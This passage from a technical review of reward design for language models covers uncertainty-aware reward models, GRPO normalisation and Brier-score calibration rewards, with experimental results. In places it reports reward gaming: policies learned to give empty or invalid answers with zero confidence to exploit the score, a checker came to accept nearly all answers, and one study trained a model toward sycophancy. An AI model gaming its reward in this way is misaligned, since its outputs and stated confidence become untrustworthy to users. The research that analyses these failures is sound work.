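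Iterative sampling gave by far the highest accuracy but a weaker policy than random sampling. Replacing the labels with uninformative ones did not lower that accuracy, so it may depend little on the labels. The replacement did lower win rates under both kinds of sampling, so the policies were learning something from the labels.

In a more realistic test, GPT-4.1 compared the preferences, and all methods trained on 5,000 pairs. Random sampling won 62.2 percent of comparisons with plain DPO, and margins taken from the scores won 56.9 percent. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-adjusted win rates were 11.1 percent for random sampling, 10.4 percent for score-based margins and 7.7 percent for plain DPO. The difference between the first two was within the margin of error.

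This is direct evidence of better policies, though it comes from DPO rather than reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. It's weaker evidence that more accurate gaps caused the improvement. In the GPT-4.1 test, the weighted loss had the highest correlation with UltraFeedback's gaps (0.15, compared with 0.14 for random sampling), but its policy won only 50.7 percent of comparisons with plain DPO.

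### Discounting uncertain scores

A calibrated gap gives the average outcome over many pairs, but it doesn't show which individual scores are unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer and uses the width of that range to weaken GRPO updates.

The model outputs a series of quantiles, which are values that the true rating should fall below with given probabilities. The median is the score. The method takes the narrowest run of neighbouring quantiles as an interval, and uses held-out ratings to decide how many quantiles it must span to contain the true rating 90 percent of the time. This last step is a form of *conformal prediction*, which guarantees that the 90 percent rate holds on average across new answers, as long as they come from the same distribution as the held-out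 ones.

During policy training, the interval's width gives each score a noise variance $\tau_i^2$. Subtracting the group's average noise variance from the variance of its scores leaves an estimate $s^2$ of the real differences, with a floor just above zero. The new advantage is

$$\tilde A_i = \frac{s^2}{s^2+\tau_i^2}\cdot\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}.$$

If every score has the same noise, this multiplies GRPO's advantages by the share of the standard deviation that reflects real differences. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.027 in both example groups. Group A's advantages barely change. Group B's entire spread counts as noise, so its advantages nearly vanish, as they should when the answers are equally good. The compressed version of group A would also lose its advantages unless its intervals were correspondingly narrow.

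Pan and colleagues illustrate the problem with four responses to a request for a brief tip. A good response scores 8, while a long, repetitive one scores 20 and raises the mean to 9. GRPO gives them advantages of −0.15 and +1.66. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 for the long response and 1 for the others, the new formula lowers the long one's advantage to +0.40, but it also lowers the good one's to −0.22. The good response's advantage stays negative because the mean $\bar r$ still weights all scores equally, and multiplying by a positive weight can't change a sign. A mean that gave unreliable scores less weight would fix this.

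The conversion from interval width to noise also seems to overstate the noise. A 90 percent interval of a normal distribution is 3.29 standard deviations wide, but the published formula divides the full width by 1.645. That doubles the estimated standard deviation and could erase real differences.

The team ranked test answers by interval width and checked the reward model's predicted ratings for the half with the narrowest intervals. In that half, its predictions explained 54, 79 and 99 percent of the variance in the ratings on three datasets, compared with 53, 77 and 96 percent for the best of the other uncertainty methods. The abstract says that the method reduces reward hacking and improves alignment, but the paper reports no policy training and leaves online tests to future work. Those tests matter because training moves the policy toward answers unlike the held-out ones, which the coverage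 guarantee doesn't extend to. The dropout passes in reward clustering have a similar weakness.

### Why pass/fail rewards favour guessing

Scores also affect how much confidence a policy expresses in its answers. Suppose a policy answers a question correctly with probability $p$, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess earns $p$ on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing earns more whenever $p$ is above zero, even at 1 percent. The reward also does not depend on how confident the answer sounds.

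If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses $c$ and abstaining earns 0, a guess with probability $p$ of being correct earns $p - c(1-p)$ on average. This is positive only if $p > c/(1+c)$, so with $c = 1$ the policy should abstain when $p$ is below 50 percent. Partial credit for abstaining also sets a threshold. Neither scheme gives the policy a reason to distinguish between probabilities on the same side of the threshold, such as 55 and 95 percent when the threshold is 50.

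Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the policy state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 along with its answer. They subtract a *Brier score*, the squared difference between $q$ and the outcome:

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - \big(q - \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\big)^2.$$

A right answer earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. The expected reward is therefore

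$$p\big[1-(1-q)^2\big] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The last term is zero only if $q = p$, so the policy does best by reporting its confidence honestly, which earns $p^2$. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, it should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

Because the expected reward is the square of $p$, a policy that reports its confidence accurately gains less from progress on hard problems than from equal progress on easy ones. Raising $p$ from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. Under a plain pass/fail reward, both add 0.1.

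The weight $\lambda$ on the Brier term also matters. An answer given with honest confidence earns $p - \lambda p(1-p)$. If $\lambda$ exceeds 1, this is negative for small $p$, and the policy would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0. The logarithmic score has the same problem at any weight because its penalty has no upper limit. When the logarithmic score has a weight of 1, an honest answer beats a deliberately wrong one only if $p$ is above about 65 percent.

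Damani and colleagues confirmed this in a toy task where the policy predicts the next draw from an unknown distribution over five options. With the logarithmic score, the policy learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, while with the Brier score it was right 34 percent of the time. On real questions, the logarithmic score didn't cause this collapse, but it gave slightly worse accuracy and calibration than the Brier score.

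### Experiments with the Brier reward

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The team removed some of the needed paragraphs from the training questions, so the policy often had to answer without enough evidence. They then tested the policy on HotpotQA and six other datasets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other datasets, accuracy | Other datasets, ECE |
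|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Pass/fail | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Pass/fail, plus a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Half credit for abstaining | 62.1% | 0.31 | 54.0% | 0.35 |
| Pass/fail and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier term greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. Pass/fail training reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA, because accuracy rose toward the model's confidence, which had been far too high. It made calibration worse on the other datasets.

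The Brier-trained policy's confidence also helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A low ECE doesn't guarantee this, since stating 62 percent every time could also give an ECE of 0.03. In 69 percent of pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the policy's confidence was higher for the right one, compared with 50 percent, or chance, after pass/fail training. Part of the improvement in calibration came from prompting the policy to analyze its doubts in writing. Without that analysis its ECE was 0.09, while adding one to the pass/fail policy lowered its ECE only to 0.34.

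On mathematics, the Brier term lowered the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy was 72.7 percent instead of 72.9. The ECE also fell in HotpotQA runs with two other models, from 0.38 to 0.09 with OLMo-2-7B but only from 0.36 to 0.23 with Qwen3-8B.

The correctness term is essential. When trained on the Brier score alone, the policy learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated but never correct.

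A Brier reward also calibrates confidence to the checker's verdict, which may be wrong. In the *Verifier Errors in RLVR* runs, the checker came to accept nearly every answer although few were correct, so reporting close to 100 percent confidence would have earned the highest Brier reward. Damani's team kept only mathematics problems with numerical answers, partly because checker errors can destabilise training.

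However, rewarding false answers doesn't always clearly change a model's calibration. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, used GRPO to reward Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on 1,000 multiple-choice questions rose from 0.097 to 0.103, a change within chance variation. The model had often resisted the planted answers before training, so the test may have been too weak to show an effect.

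### How group normalisation can undo the Brier reward

Damani's team left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation and suggested that this might help the policy learn from extreme miscalibration. The reward formula provides a stronger reason. Suppose all eight attempts at a question reach the same answer, with confidences $q$ slightly above and below 0.7. If the answer is right, the reward rises with $q$ at a rate of $2(1-q) = 0.6$. If it is wrong, the reward falls at a rate of $2q = 1.4$. Over many such questions, where the answer is right with probability $p = 0.7$, the two effects balance because $0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.3 \times 1.4$. Dividing by the standard deviation would remove the difference between the two rates and upset this balance.

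The division scales the advantages in both kinds of group to the same size. The 70 percent of groups with a right answer then outweigh the 30 percent with a wrong one, so confidence drifts toward 1. When $p$ is below one half, confidence drifts toward 0 instead. The reward still has its optimum at $q = p$, but the normalised update no longer moves confidence to that value. The distortion is smaller in groups that mix right and wrong answers, because the same divisor applies to both.

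### Pointwise scores or margins

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) had less success with the Brier reward in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics and varied the weight of the Brier term. Varying the weight traded accuracy for calibration, and no weight consistently improved both. The derivation above doesn't rule that out, because it describes the best possible policy, not the path training takes.

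Their alternative scores confidence during the reasoning. The trainer cuts a solution off at several points and forces the model to answer several times from each. A small network, the *probe*, reads the model's internal state at each point and estimates the chance of success. The reward is then

$$R = \pm 1 + \lambda\,\big(\bar C_{+} - \bar C_{-}\big),$$

where the first term is +1 for a right final answer and −1 for a wrong one. $\bar C_{+}$ is the probe's average confidence at points from which at least half of the forced answers were right, and $\bar C_{-}$ is its average at the other points. Averages of 0.75 and 0.35 with $\lambda = 0.1$ would add 0.04 to the reward.

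If the policy stated its own confidence, such a margin would reward exaggeration. A statement made with confidence $q$ that is right with probability $p$ would earn $(2p-1)q$ on average, so the best $q$ would be 1 or 0. The confidence stays realistic here because the probe learns separately, by cross-entropy on the observed success rates.

Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, plain GRPO reached 62.1 percent accuracy with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.130. The Brier reward gave 61.0 percent accuracy with an ECE of 0.189, and the margin reward gave 61.8 percent with an ECE of 0.091. But the Brier-trained policy stated its confidence in words, while the confidence of the other two was measured with probes, so its higher ECE may be due to the reward, the way confidence was measured, or both.

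A second comparison used the probe throughout. The table shows accuracy and ECE on two years of AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition.

| Reward for confidence | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, final answer only | 49.6%; 0.224 | 36.6%; 0.317 |
| Margin, final answer only | 45.6%; 0.122 | 32.8%; 0.201 |
| Brier, during the reasoning | 49.3%; 0.064 | 35.0%; 0.171 |
| Margin, during the reasoning | 49.2%; 0.061 | 36.0%; 0.123 |

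For the Brier reward, scoring confidence during the reasoning made a larger difference than switching to the margin. When confidence was already scored this way, the switch hardly changed the 2024 results but helped on the 2025 problems.

Group normalisation may have contributed to the weak results of the Brier reward. Wang and colleagues describe GRPO with the usual division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and the methods shared their training settings. This division would push the Brier-trained policy towards overconfidence on questions it usually answers correctly, and on all five mathematics benchmarks the policy's calibration error came entirely from overconfidence. Repeating the Brier runs without the division would test this explanation.
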